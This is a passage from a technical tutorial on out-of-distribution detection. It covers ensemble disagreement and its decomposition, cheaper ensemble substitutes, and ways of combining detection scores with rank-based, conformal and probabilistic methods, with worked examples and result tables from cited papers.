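Calibration compares confidence with accuracy on one particular distribution. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 95% on held-out digits and gets 95% of them right. If someone blurs the digits, its confidence might fall to 90% and its accuracy to 70%. $T$ was chosen without any blurred digits, so nothing ensured that confidence would fall as much as accuracy. A higher temperature would correct the average confidence on blurred digits but make it too low on sharp ones.

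In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared calibration on familiar and shifted images across many networks. They used the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A network's calibration error on familiar images had little correlation with its calibration error on shifted ones. With a squared version of the measure, the two did correlate for CIFAR-10 networks, but ImageNet networks split into two groups with different trends.

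A perfectly calibrated model can still be a poor detector. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a language model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word's overall frequency, which makes it perfectly calibrated. The equivalent digit classifier would give every digit a probability of 10% for every image, so its entropy would be 2.30 for both a clear 7 and a shoe.

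### Training several networks

Hansen and Salamon wrote about neural network ensembles in 1990, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell turned them into a standard way of estimating uncertainty in 2017. Valdenegro-Toro gives five as the typical number of networks, or members, and the procedure is simple:

1. Create $M$ networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set.
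3. Run the new input through all of them and average their softmax probabilities.
4. Use the entropy of the average as the score, or measure how much the members disagree.

The members usually reach similar accuracy with different weights, because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Practitioners often also shuffle the data differently for each member, but this seems to matter little. It raised disagreement by only about 4% on average in small language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained.

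The entropy of the average splits into two parts. If member $m$ outputs the probabilities $p_m$ and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The first part is the mean entropy of the members. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero when all members output the same probabilities and grows as their outputs diverge, so it measures their disagreement. A high value means the input is dissimilar to the training data. The table shows the calculation for two members and two classes.

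| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of average | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average, so scoring by its entropy or its maximum gives them the same score. In the first row, both members split their probability evenly, as they might for a digit drawn halfway between a 1 and a 7. In the second, each member is nearly certain of a different class, which suggests that the training data didn't determine how to classify this input. The third row looks like the output for a familiar input, but it would look the same if both members were wrong.

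The two parts are usually called data uncertainty and model uncertainty. A later section discusses whether they separate ambiguous labels from unfamiliar inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object to the names because the mean member entropy also includes anything that all the members fail to learn. For example, two networks too small to distinguish a 1 from a 7 would produce the first row even for a clear digit.

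### The regression version

A network that predicts a number has no softmax probabilities, so the variance of the members' predictions $\mu_m$ takes the place of $I$. If each member also outputs a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the noise it expects in the answer, the total again has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

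Suppose three networks predict 8, 10 and 12 rings for a shellfish from the Abalone data, each with a noise variance of 4. Their disagreement is 2.67, which added to the mean noise variance gives a total of 6.67. For a more unusual shellfish they might predict 4, 10 and 16, which raises the disagreement to 24. Valdenegro-Toro warns that the noise variance is valid only inside the training distribution, since the networks learned it from training examples. This is a reason to score unfamiliar inputs by disagreement alone. Unlike entropy, disagreement has no upper limit and depends on the units of the target, so its threshold has to be set using held-out inputs.

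### Is it the disagreement that helps?

Network ensembles often detect OOD inputs better than their individual members do, and Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that they also perform well on corrupted images. The popular explanation is that the members give similar predictions on familiar inputs because they share training data, while their predictions can differ elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that averaging several networks gives a better model than a single network, and its probabilities may be more sensible on all inputs.

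Abe and colleagues set out to separate the two explanations. They trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Instead of entropy they used $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which splits in the same way:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \text{variance of the members' probabilities}$$

The variance across ensemble members was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as expected. Among images with the same mean member uncertainty, the difference shrank to at most a few percentage points and was often not statistically significant. This suggests that shifted images produce more disagreement because the members are individually less certain about them. If the difference had disappeared entirely, disagreement would add nothing to a detector that already used the mean member uncertainty.

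A single larger network gave much the same benefit as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet18s with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet18. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10's test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Averaging lowers the Brier score by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities, so their disagreement on an image seems to indicate how much a larger network would help with it.

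All of their shifted sets contain only the known classes, so these experiments don't cover semantic shift. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) addresses OOD detection directly and also rejects the popular explanation, for convolutional networks at the scale of ImageNet. It attributes the gain to the members making different detection mistakes. If one network gives a strange image a familiar-looking score, the others may not, and averaging reduces the error. The same reasoning applies to any score. Averaging the members' energy, $-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high for dissimilar inputs and is computed directly from the logits, gave better detection in the paper.

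*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares the scores directly. A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of one value. Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of weights from these distributions and treated them as the members of an ensemble. The table gives AUROCs with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and weights pretrained on ImageNet.

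| OOD images | One ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, entropy of average | Bayesian network, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| Places365 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.608 |
| Textures | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.564 |

Averaging helped slightly, and disagreement alone did far worse than the entropy of one ordinary network. On MNIST, with networks trained from scratch, disagreement and the entropy of the average performed almost equally well, and both did much better than the ordinary network. With 500 training images, the ordinary network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 on Fashion-MNIST, against 0.83 for the entropy of the Bayesian average. The Bayesian network also classified digits more accurately (92.6% against 84.2%), which may explain some of that gain. Weights drawn from one trained distribution may also differ less than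 those of separately trained networks, so this is only indirect evidence about ensembles of ordinary networks.

### How members can agree and all be wrong

The members of an ensemble share their architecture, training procedure and data, so they also share any mistake that comes from these. If every 7 in the training set has a crossbar, all the members may classify a plain 7 as a 1 with high confidence, and adding members can't reveal the mistake.

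Disagreement between ensemble members can also depend on how their weights were initialised. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and every training input has $x_2 = 0$ and the label $x_1$. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ is always multiplied by zero. For the new input (0, 1), each member therefore predicts its random starting value of $w_2$. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions are all almost exactly zero. If the standard deviation is 1, the members disagree a hundred times as much. The training data are the same in both cases and don't determine the correct answer for (0, 1), which could be 5.

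*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that where the data leave the model undetermined, disagreement between ensemble members is noise from their random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. Where the training objective determines the model, the members converge and their disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. The paper places practical ensembles between these extremes. The first result is less damaging for ranking inputs than for measuring uncertainty. In the example, an input with a larger $x_2$ gets a higher score whatever the scale of the starting weights, but a disagreement of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in every ensemble.

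Ensemble members that agree too much are also a problem in practice. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), separately trained graph networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed under covariate shift, even as their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the log loss by less than 3%.

### Disagreement in very large models

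Kirsch reported in 2024 that disagreement between ensemble members shrinks as models grow, and called this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The proposed explanation is that a large network already behaves like an ensemble. If each member were itself the average of ten independent networks, the variance between members would fall to a tenth, even with no new training data.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect in language models, mostly by comparing models of the same size that differed only in their random seed. They split the average loss of the members, $\bar L$, using the loss of the pooled prediction, $L_{\text{pool}}$, and the lowest loss that any model could achieve, $E$:

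$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

The first bracket on the right is the gain from pooling, which is larger the more the members disagree. The second is the error that the members share, which can't be detected from their disagreement. Both shrink as a power of model size. In one family, the fitted exponents are 0.152 and 0.256, so a model ten times as large has about 30% less disagreement and about 45% less shared error. Disagreement shrinks, as Kirsch found, but it makes up a growing share of the remaining error. How fast that share grows depends on the estimate of $E$, which is uncertain.

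They think this goes against Abe and colleagues, because at some size several models should beat one larger model for the same budget. That is mostly a forecast so far. In their tests, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger model, although some had a lower loss on specialised data such as chess games and chemical formulas. The members also disagreed more on such data. At the larger sizes, this disagreement ranked passages by their estimated error better than one model's entropy did, which is evidence that it can contain useful information. But unlike Abe and colleagues, they didn't hold the members' own uncertainty fixed, so the main finding of the 2022 paper stands for image classifiers.

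### Cheaper substitutes

Training a single network partway, then copying it and finishing the copies separately, saves computation, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it loses much of the disagreement between copies. By their fitted formula, splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement, and splitting with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. Training only small add-on matrices for each copy, a technique called LoRA, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

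*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble from one trained network. It makes each member by randomly changing the weights of a hidden layer, then refitting the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on a sample of training images stay close to the original ones. This correction works for inputs that resemble the sample but may fail for others, causing the members' outputs to diverge. The table compares AUROCs for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

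| Method | Accuracy | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.74% | 0.8798 | 0.9325 |
| Five separately trained networks | 96.56% | 0.9110 | 0.9463 |
| Perturb and Correct | 95.59% | 0.9155 | 0.9509 |

Perturb and Correct was slightly better at detection than the separately trained networks, though the difference on far OOD images was within the variation between runs. The separately trained networks were more accurate. The score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so the result doesn't show that disagreement on its own is a good detector.

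Building the ensemble this way saves training time. The original network took 8,010 seconds to train, and building the members added at most about 100 seconds. Training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds, or more than four and a half days. Prediction time is unchanged, at about 7.5 milliseconds per image with 50 members.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the method reached 0.765 on near OOD images and 0.879 on far ones, compared with 0.788 and 0.926 for Mahalanobis distance. It did best overall on 11 simulated robots, where the networks predict how the robot will move. But in a separate set of runs on the humanoid robot, its AUROC was 0.343, which means strange inputs usually got lower scores than ordinary ones.

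A last-layer ensemble takes even less compute. It trains several small output layers, or heads, on the embeddings from one frozen encoder, so a new input needs only one pass through the encoder. Its weakness is that heads trained on the same embeddings tend to converge on the same function. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that discourages correlation between the heads' internal activations. In an experiment with ten members and a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised the variance of the heads' predictions to 0.0093, from 0.00005 for heads with merely dissimilar weights, compared with 0.0221 for ten separate networks.

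The extra disagreement didn't improve detection there. On unseen CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was 0.591 for the penalised heads, 0.623 for one network's softmax confidence and 0.666 for the ten separate networks. On SVHN, even the separate networks' disagreement (0.672) did worse than one network's confidence (0.723). With a stronger encoder, a frozen ResNet18, the penalty did help:

| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
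|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of 32 plain heads | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Disagreement of 32 penalised heads | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Softmax confidence of the original network | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| kNN distance | 0.887 | 0.934 |

So the improved heads only matched the softmax baseline, and kNN distance beat both. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that kNN does better, but point out that their method needs no stored training embeddings and provides calibrated probabilities. Like every score computed from the embedding alone, their score misses anything the encoder has discarded.

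Forcing too much disagreement can also make results worse. Raising the penalty to eight times its best value cut the ResNet18 results to 0.765 and 0.833. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied a diversity penalty to whole networks, it made the individual members worse by about as much as the extra disagreement helped the average.

### Disagreement against other detectors

*OOD-RL-Bench* tests ensemble disagreement outside image classification. A trained controller lands a simulated spacecraft, and a third of the way through each flight the benchmark introduces one of nine faults, such as sensor noise, a stuck engine or altered physics. Eight detectors learn from 30 normal flights and score every later time step, with high scores meaning abnormal. The ensemble's networks predict the craft's next state from its current state and the chosen action, and the score is the variance of their predictions.

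Scores also drift during normal flights. Even without a fault, disagreement separates the late part of a normal flight from the early part with an AUROC of about 0.67. The benchmark therefore compares each faulty time step with the same time step of a normal flight. The table gives the average over the nine faults. The last column is the share of normal time steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the faulty ones.

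| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of an ensemble | 0.874 | 37.8% |
| Statistics of recent time steps | 0.839 | 38.4% |
| Density of the training data | 0.730 | 60.9% |
| Disagreement of an ensemble | 0.720 | 64.2% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% |
| Local divergence of trajectories | 0.539 | 74.2% |
| Cumulative deviation | 0.495 | 80.6% |

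Ensemble disagreement came fourth and wasn't the best detector for any of the nine faults. The winning method also uses several networks, but it compares their predictions with what the spacecraft did next. Disagreement can miss errors when the members agree and are all wrong. If the physics changes while the craft is in an ordinary position, every member predicts the same ordinary next state, so disagreement stays low. Comparing that prediction with the real next state reveals the error one step later. Few classifiers can use this approach, because the correct label for an image is rarely available right after the prediction.

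The winning detector took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm after a fault, compared with 132 for disagreement, largely because its threshold was the highest error on held-out normal data. All the results come from one environment and one controller, and none of the detectors uses kNN distance.

### When M networks are worth training

Training $M$ networks instead of one multiplies the training time, the storage and the computation per prediction by $M$. When the members' predictions are close together, their expected disagreement is about $1 - 1/M$ of what an unlimited number of members would give. That is 50% for two members, 80% for five and 90% for ten, so going from five to ten adds little.

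The best reason to use an ensemble is that it predicts more accurately, and the better score is a bonus. In Quint's CIFAR-10 experiment, an ensemble of five networks was about 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a single network. The fair comparison is with one larger network that uses the same total compute, which often does as well for image classifiers. But training a larger network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model.

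If the only aim is to flag unfamiliar inputs, adding a kNN distance or Perturb and Correct to an existing classifier takes less compute than training separate networks. The case for separate networks is stronger in regression, where there is no softmax confidence to use instead. A random forest already contains many separately trained trees, so measuring their disagreement takes almost no extra compute. Abe and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to random forests.

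A small trial can show whether an ensemble improves detection on a particular task. With three networks and some examples of likely shifts, a user can compute the AUROC of four scores: the entropy of one network's output, the mean entropy of the members' outputs, the entropy of their average output, and the members' disagreement. If the mean entropy does as well as the last two scores, the members' differences add nothing to detection, and training more members is unlikely to help.

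## Combining the scores and setting a threshold

A kNN distance depends on the scale of the latent space, a reconstruction error is an average of squared pixel differences, and a confidence lies between 0 and 1. If we add these scores without rescaling them, the one with the largest values dominates. Suppose ordinary images have kNN distances between 1 and 30 and reconstruction errors below 0.05. An image with a distance of 5 and an error of 1 is plainly abnormal, but its total of 6 is lower than that of an ordinary image with a distance of 10.

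Dividing each signal by its standard deviation, as Denouden and colleagues did, gives the signals the same spread, but their distributions can still differ in shape, so the same scaled value can be rarer for one signal than for another. About 0.1% of values in a normal distribution lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8% in an exponential one. Ranks avoid this problem because "higher than 99% of the training values" means the same thing for every signal.

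### SAGE's formula

SAGE compares ranks. Schreyer and colleagues compute three numbers for every training input: the logarithm of the mean kNN distance, the reconstruction error, and the negative logarithm of the calibrated confidence. High values of all three mean dissimilar. (The logarithms don't affect the ranks.) For a new input $x$ and signal $s_j$, the exceedance probability is the share of the $n$ training inputs with a more extreme value:

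$$q_j(x) = \frac{\#\{i : s_j(x_i) > s_j(x)\}}{n}$$

The SAGE score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$S(x) = \bigl(q_1(x)\, q_2(x)\, q_3(x)\bigr)^{1/3}$$

The direction has now reversed, so a low SAGE score means the input is unlike the training data. Here is the calculation for one invented digit, using the 60,000 MNIST training images as the reference.

| Signal | Training images with a higher value | Exceedance probability |
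|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 12,000 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction error | 3,000 | 0.05 |
| Negative log confidence | 48,000 | 0.80 |

The product is 0.008 and its cube root is 0.2. SAGE keeps inputs whose score is at least the threshold, so this digit just passes at a threshold of 0.2, the strictest in the paper's main tests.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to a single small value than the ordinary average. Exceedance probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.09. This sensitivity helps when one signal fails. Schreyer and colleagues found that blurred CIFAR-10 images had lower reconstruction errors than the training images, and that the classifier assigned full confidence to some images of pure colour noise. In both cases the other two signals were extreme enough to reject the images.

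If one signal has an exceedance probability of 1, the other two must be quite extreme to reject the input. Their probabilities must multiply to less than 0.001 to bring the score below 0.1, which happens if both signals are in the most extreme 3% of training values. A single signal can also reject an input, but if the other two have probabilities of 0.5, it must be in the most extreme 0.4%.

The method is less clear for regression. For Abalone, the paper lists the predicted value in place of a classifier's confidence. If SAGE ranks that value directly, an abalone gets a lower score just because the model predicts many rings, even though such a prediction isn't a sign of uncertainty.

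### Why a threshold of 0.1 doesn't discard 10%

The SAGE score is not a p-value. When the input is familiar, a p-value falls at or below any level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so rejecting everything below 0.1 would discard at most 10% of familiar inputs. Each exceedance probability has roughly this property, but the SAGE score is their geometric mean, which doesn't.

Suppose the three probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then each $-\ln q_j$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and their sum has a gamma distribution. With $a = -3\ln t$, the share of familiar inputs that score below a threshold $t$ is

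$$P(S < t) = t^3\left(1 + a + \frac{a^2}{2}\right)$$

At the opposite extreme, the three signals move together exactly. All three probabilities are then equal, so the score equals each of them and the share is $t$.

| Threshold | Discarded if independent | Discarded if identical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 14.0% | 20% |

On MNIST, a threshold of 0.1 discarded 6.3% of the training images, about twice what independence between the signals predicts. The training images had an average score of 0.444, compared with $(3/4)^3 = 0.422$ expected under independence and 0.5 if the signals were identical. Each exceedance probability is uniform on the training set by construction, so dependence between the signals is the natural explanation for both differences from the independent case.

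Schreyer and colleagues nevertheless call the signals independent, based on Pearson correlations, which measure only linear association. Their maps of the MNIST latent space suggest that the signals are related. Confidence is lowest near the centre and between the clusters, where training points are also sparse, and reconstruction error is highest near the centre and at the edges of clusters. An image that lands near the centre will therefore tend to look unusual by all three measures.

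SAGE is closely related to Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values from independent tests. Fisher's statistic for three of them is

$$-2\sum_{j=1}^{3}\ln q_j = -6\ln S$$

If the tests are independent and nothing is abnormal, this statistic has a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom. For the digit with a SAGE score of 0.2, the statistic is 9.66 and the p-value is 0.14, which matches the 14.0% in the table. The two methods rank inputs identically, and Fisher's method only adds a final conversion to a p-value. That conversion assumes independence, so it would be wrong for SAGE. It would give 6.3% of the MNIST training images a p-value of 0.032 or less.

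A cruder conversion works however the three scores depend on one another. Let $X = -\ln S$, which is the average of the three exponential variables $-\ln q_j$. For any constant $c$, the amount by which $X$ exceeds $c$ is at most the average amount by which the three variables exceed it, and this average has mean $e^{-c}$. If $S \le t$, then $X$ exceeds $c = -\ln t - 1$ by at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most $e^{-c} = e\,t$. So multiplying the score by $e \approx 2.72$ gives a valid p-value as long as the individual exceedance probabilities are valid. The bound is conservative. At a threshold of 0.1 it is 27%, far above the 6.3% observed.

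### Two defects in the reference values

If a signal is higher than every training value, its exceedance probability is 0, and so is the whole SAGE score, whatever the other two signals are. A reconstruction error slightly above the training maximum has the same effect as one a hundred times higher. This rarely causes false alarms with a large reference set, since a new image of a familiar kind has only about one chance in 60,000 of exceeding all the MNIST training values on a given signal. The bigger problem is that the score can't rank images that are exactly at zero, and Schreyer and colleagues report that most of their transformed MNIST images scored zero or nearly zero.

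The reference values also come from the training inputs, which the model usually reconstructs more accurately and classifies more confidently than new ones. New familiar inputs therefore appear more unusual than they are. If an overfitted autoencoder's errors were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on training images and between 0 and 1.25 on new familiar ones, a fifth of the new images would have larger errors than any training image and would score zero. The problem hardly arises on MNIST, where held-out test images averaged 0.441 and training images averaged 0.444. It could be much worse with a larger model or a smaller dataset.

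The repair is to use held-out familiar inputs as the reference and to add one to both counts. If $r$ of the $n$ held-out inputs have a value at least as extreme as the new input's, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

Conformal methods have guarantees that depend only on ranks. A conformal p-value for a new input is the number of held-out inputs that score at least as high, plus one, divided by the total number of held-out inputs plus one. Adding one counts the new input among the reference values, so the result can't be zero. With 999 held-out inputs, the lowest possible value is 0.001. *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) analyses the use of these p-values for detecting outliers.

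Replacing SAGE's three exceedance probabilities with conformal p-values fixes the zeros and the bias from training data, but the geometric mean still isn't a p-value. A second comparison solves that:

1. Set aside familiar inputs that played no part in training the model or choosing its temperature, and divide them into groups A and B.
2. For each input in B, compute a conformal p-value for each of the three signals, using A as the reference.
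3. Take the geometric mean of the three.
4. Treat the new input in the same way, then count how many inputs in B have an equal or lower combined score. If B has $n_B$ inputs and the count is $r_B$, the final p-value is $(r_B+1)/(n_B+1)$.

The last step compares complete combined scores, so any dependence between the signals is already included. A low result means dissimilar.

The size of group A still affects the combined score. Suppose a new input's reconstruction error is larger than any in A, and its other two p-values are 0.5 and 0.8. The geometric mean is 0.034 if A has 9,999 inputs, but 0.159 if it has only 99. A threshold copied from another system, or from SAGE's original version, therefore has no fixed meaning. Adding one when computing the p-values also doesn't restore the ranking of extreme inputs, because all values beyond the reference set still get the same p-value. A system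 that needs to rank them can break ties with the raw signals.

### What the conformal p-value guarantees

The guarantee concerns familiar inputs only. If the new input and the $n$ held-out inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

for every $\alpha$. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The proof takes only a few lines. The new input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, and $p$ is that rank divided by $n+1$, counting from the most extreme. With 999 held-out inputs, $p$ is at most 0.05 only if the new score is among the 50 most extreme of 1,000, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only raise $p$. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model.

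For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't show that the detector can find OOD inputs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, its conformal p-values would still be valid, but the system would flag familiar and OOD inputs at the same 5% rate.

The 5% is also an average over many possible held-out sets, while a user has just one. Bates and colleagues derive how much the false-alarm rate varies between them. When $\alpha(n+1)$ is a whole number and there are no ties, its standard deviation is

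$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 2.2 percentage points with 99 held-out inputs, 0.7 with 999 and 0.2 with 9,999. A system calibrated on 99 inputs could easily have a real false-alarm rate of 8%. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the particular held-out set in use.

A subgroup can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the average. If a rare disease makes up 1% of familiar scans, a detector could flag all of them and about 4% of the rest and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. A hospital that cares about the rare cases needs a separate reference set for them.

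The chance that an input is familiar depends on how common OOD inputs are. The p-value calculation doesn't include that rate, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the input has a 3% chance of being familiar.

### Adding logarithms and multiplying probabilities

Ranks aren't the only way to put scores on a common scale. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine a kNN distance $r$ with a Mahalanobis distance $m$ by adding their logarithmic confidence scores. Leaving out a constant, the result is

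$$s(x) = -\sqrt{d}\,\ln r(x) - \frac{m(x)^2}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A high score means similar. The kNN distance uses normalised embeddings from the penultimate layer. The Mahalanobis distance uses different features, namely the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer of the network. These keep some information that the last layer has lost, including the magnitudes that normalisation removes.

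Rajasekaran and colleagues avoid weights because the user would have to choose them arbitrarily, but the factor $\sqrt{d}$ is itself a weight. With 512 dimensions it is 22.6, so doubling the kNN distance lowers the score by 15.7, as much as adding 31.4 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Using $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$ would turn the kNN term into the logarithm of the density estimate from the earlier section and give it far more influence.

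The table gives average AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark for each component and for the sum.

| Training data | OOD images | Mahalanobis | kNN | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Near | 0.938 | 0.965 | 0.985 |
| MNIST | Far | 1.000 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
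| ImageNet | Near | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The sum beat kNN distance alone in seven of the eight rows. The exception was near OOD images for CIFAR-100, where the Mahalanobis distance was weak. Results on individual OOD sets show more clearly that adding a score can hurt. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.842 to 0.977 but lowered it on MNIST digits from 0.824 to 0.777. A fixed sum doesn't adjust for which score is reliable on the current input. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method of combining scores isn't based on data, and hope to change this in future work.

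Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, multiply probabilities instead, and aim for a score that estimates the chance of a correct prediction. If $D$ is the event that the input is in-distribution, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) \ge P(\text{correct} \mid x, D)\, P(D \mid x)$$

The classifier's highest softmax probability estimates the first factor on the right. For the second, they train an autoencoder whose encoder mirrors the classifier, and fit a normal distribution to its reconstruction errors on held-out images of each class $c$, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The score for an input with reconstruction error $\ell$ is

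$$\hat\rho(x) = p_{\max}\sum_c p_c\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell(x) - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $u$. A high score means that the prediction is likely to be right. Pohland and Tomlin choose $z$ so that the average score on held-out familiar images is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on them.

Suppose every class has $\mu_c = 0.02$ and $\sigma_c = 0.005$, $z$ is 1 and the top probability is 0.9. An image with an error of 0.05 scores 0.14, while one with an average error of 0.02 keeps almost all of its confidence and scores 0.90. In SAGE, by contrast, an image whose three signals are all exactly average scores about 0.5.

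The number is easier to interpret than a SAGE score, but it depends on strong assumptions. Matching the average is a weak form of calibration, which even a constant score can achieve. The estimate of $P(D \mid x)$ also doesn't account for the base rate, so an image gets the same value whether 1% or half of incoming images are OOD. Finally, the inequality leaves out correct predictions on OOD inputs. That is appropriate for unseen classes, where every prediction is wrong, but it can underestimate accuracy on blurred digits that the classifier still labels correctly.

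Pohland and Tomlin tested the score on images for robot navigation. The OOD inputs were views of a moon with signs of habitation, German 20 km/h speed-limit signs, and a park pavilion, none of which appeared in training. The table gives AUROCs for separating correctly classified images from two other groups.

| Dataset | Compared with | Softmax | kNN | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Misclassified images | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
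| Moon | OOD images | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Speed signs | Misclassified images | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Speed signs | OOD images | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Park | Misclassified images | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Park | OOD images | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The product was excellent at detecting OOD images on the moon and in the park. On the speed signs it only equalled softmax confidence, perhaps because a 20 sign looks so much like a 30 sign that the autoencoder reconstructs it well. It was worse than softmax confidence at finding the classifier's mistakes on the moon and in the park, even though it is meant to estimate whether a prediction is correct.

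It did better when Pohland and Tomlin altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation or noise of familiar images. Its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.87 on the three datasets for separating alterations that left accuracy high from those that made it low. The AUROC for kNN distance was 0.50, 0.23 and 0.49. The 0.23 was on the speed signs, where the images that the classifier could no longer classify accurately were usually closer to the training data than the ones it still could.

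### Weights fitted on OOD examples

If some signals deserve more weight than others, a user could learn the weights by computing the three signals for a set of familiar and OOD images and training a logistic regression to separate the two groups. The usual check is to fit the weights on half of an OOD dataset and test them on the other half. This detects a model that memorises individual images, but not one that learns to recognise the dataset.

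Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference by fitting combinations once with half of the OOD dataset used for testing and once with only other OOD datasets, then testing both on the same images. The starting point is a ratio between the distance to the nearest class and the variance of the distances to all classes, with nothing fitted on OOD data. The fitted versions use either numerical summaries of the class distances or the whole embedding. The table gives average AUROCs over 11 ImageNet models and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

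| Combination | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| 4 summaries, linear | 0.8951 | 0.8830 | 0.8216 | 0.7964 |
| 13 summaries, linear | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| 13 summaries, neural network | 0.9337 | 0.8984 | 0.8762 | 0.7977 |
| Whole embedding, linear | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

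On ImageNet, fitting the whole embedding appeared to raise AUROC by almost 0.10, but the gain was only about 0.025 on a new OOD dataset. On CIFAR-100, it appeared to raise AUROC by 0.137 but lowered it by 0.061 on a new dataset.

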